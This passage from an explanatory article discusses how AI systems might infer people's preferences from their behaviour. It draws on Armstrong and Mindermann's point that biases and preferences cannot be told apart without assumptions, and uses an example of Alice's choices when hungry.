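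*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes another approach, which learns how people plan from tasks where researchers already know those people's goals. One earlier study estimated drivers' skill by assuming that they didn't want to hit obstacles. That is a safe assumption, but the researchers still had to supply it, and it is hard to think of an equally safe one about people's preferences for donuts.

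No one yet knows how many assumptions a system would need. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples of biases and preferences teach a system enough to understand everything people have written about the subject. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled in the brain that the system starts making mistakes as soon as it moves beyond its examples. He thinks people's tendency to let irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay is formally very similar to a taste. A more intelligent system would not solve this problem, because there would be no clear distinction for it to learn.

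Stating the assumption at least lets the person concerned dispute it. A system could tell Alice that it treats her choices when hungry as mistakes, and ask whether she agrees. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. Alice's answer may well depend on whether she is hungry when asked.
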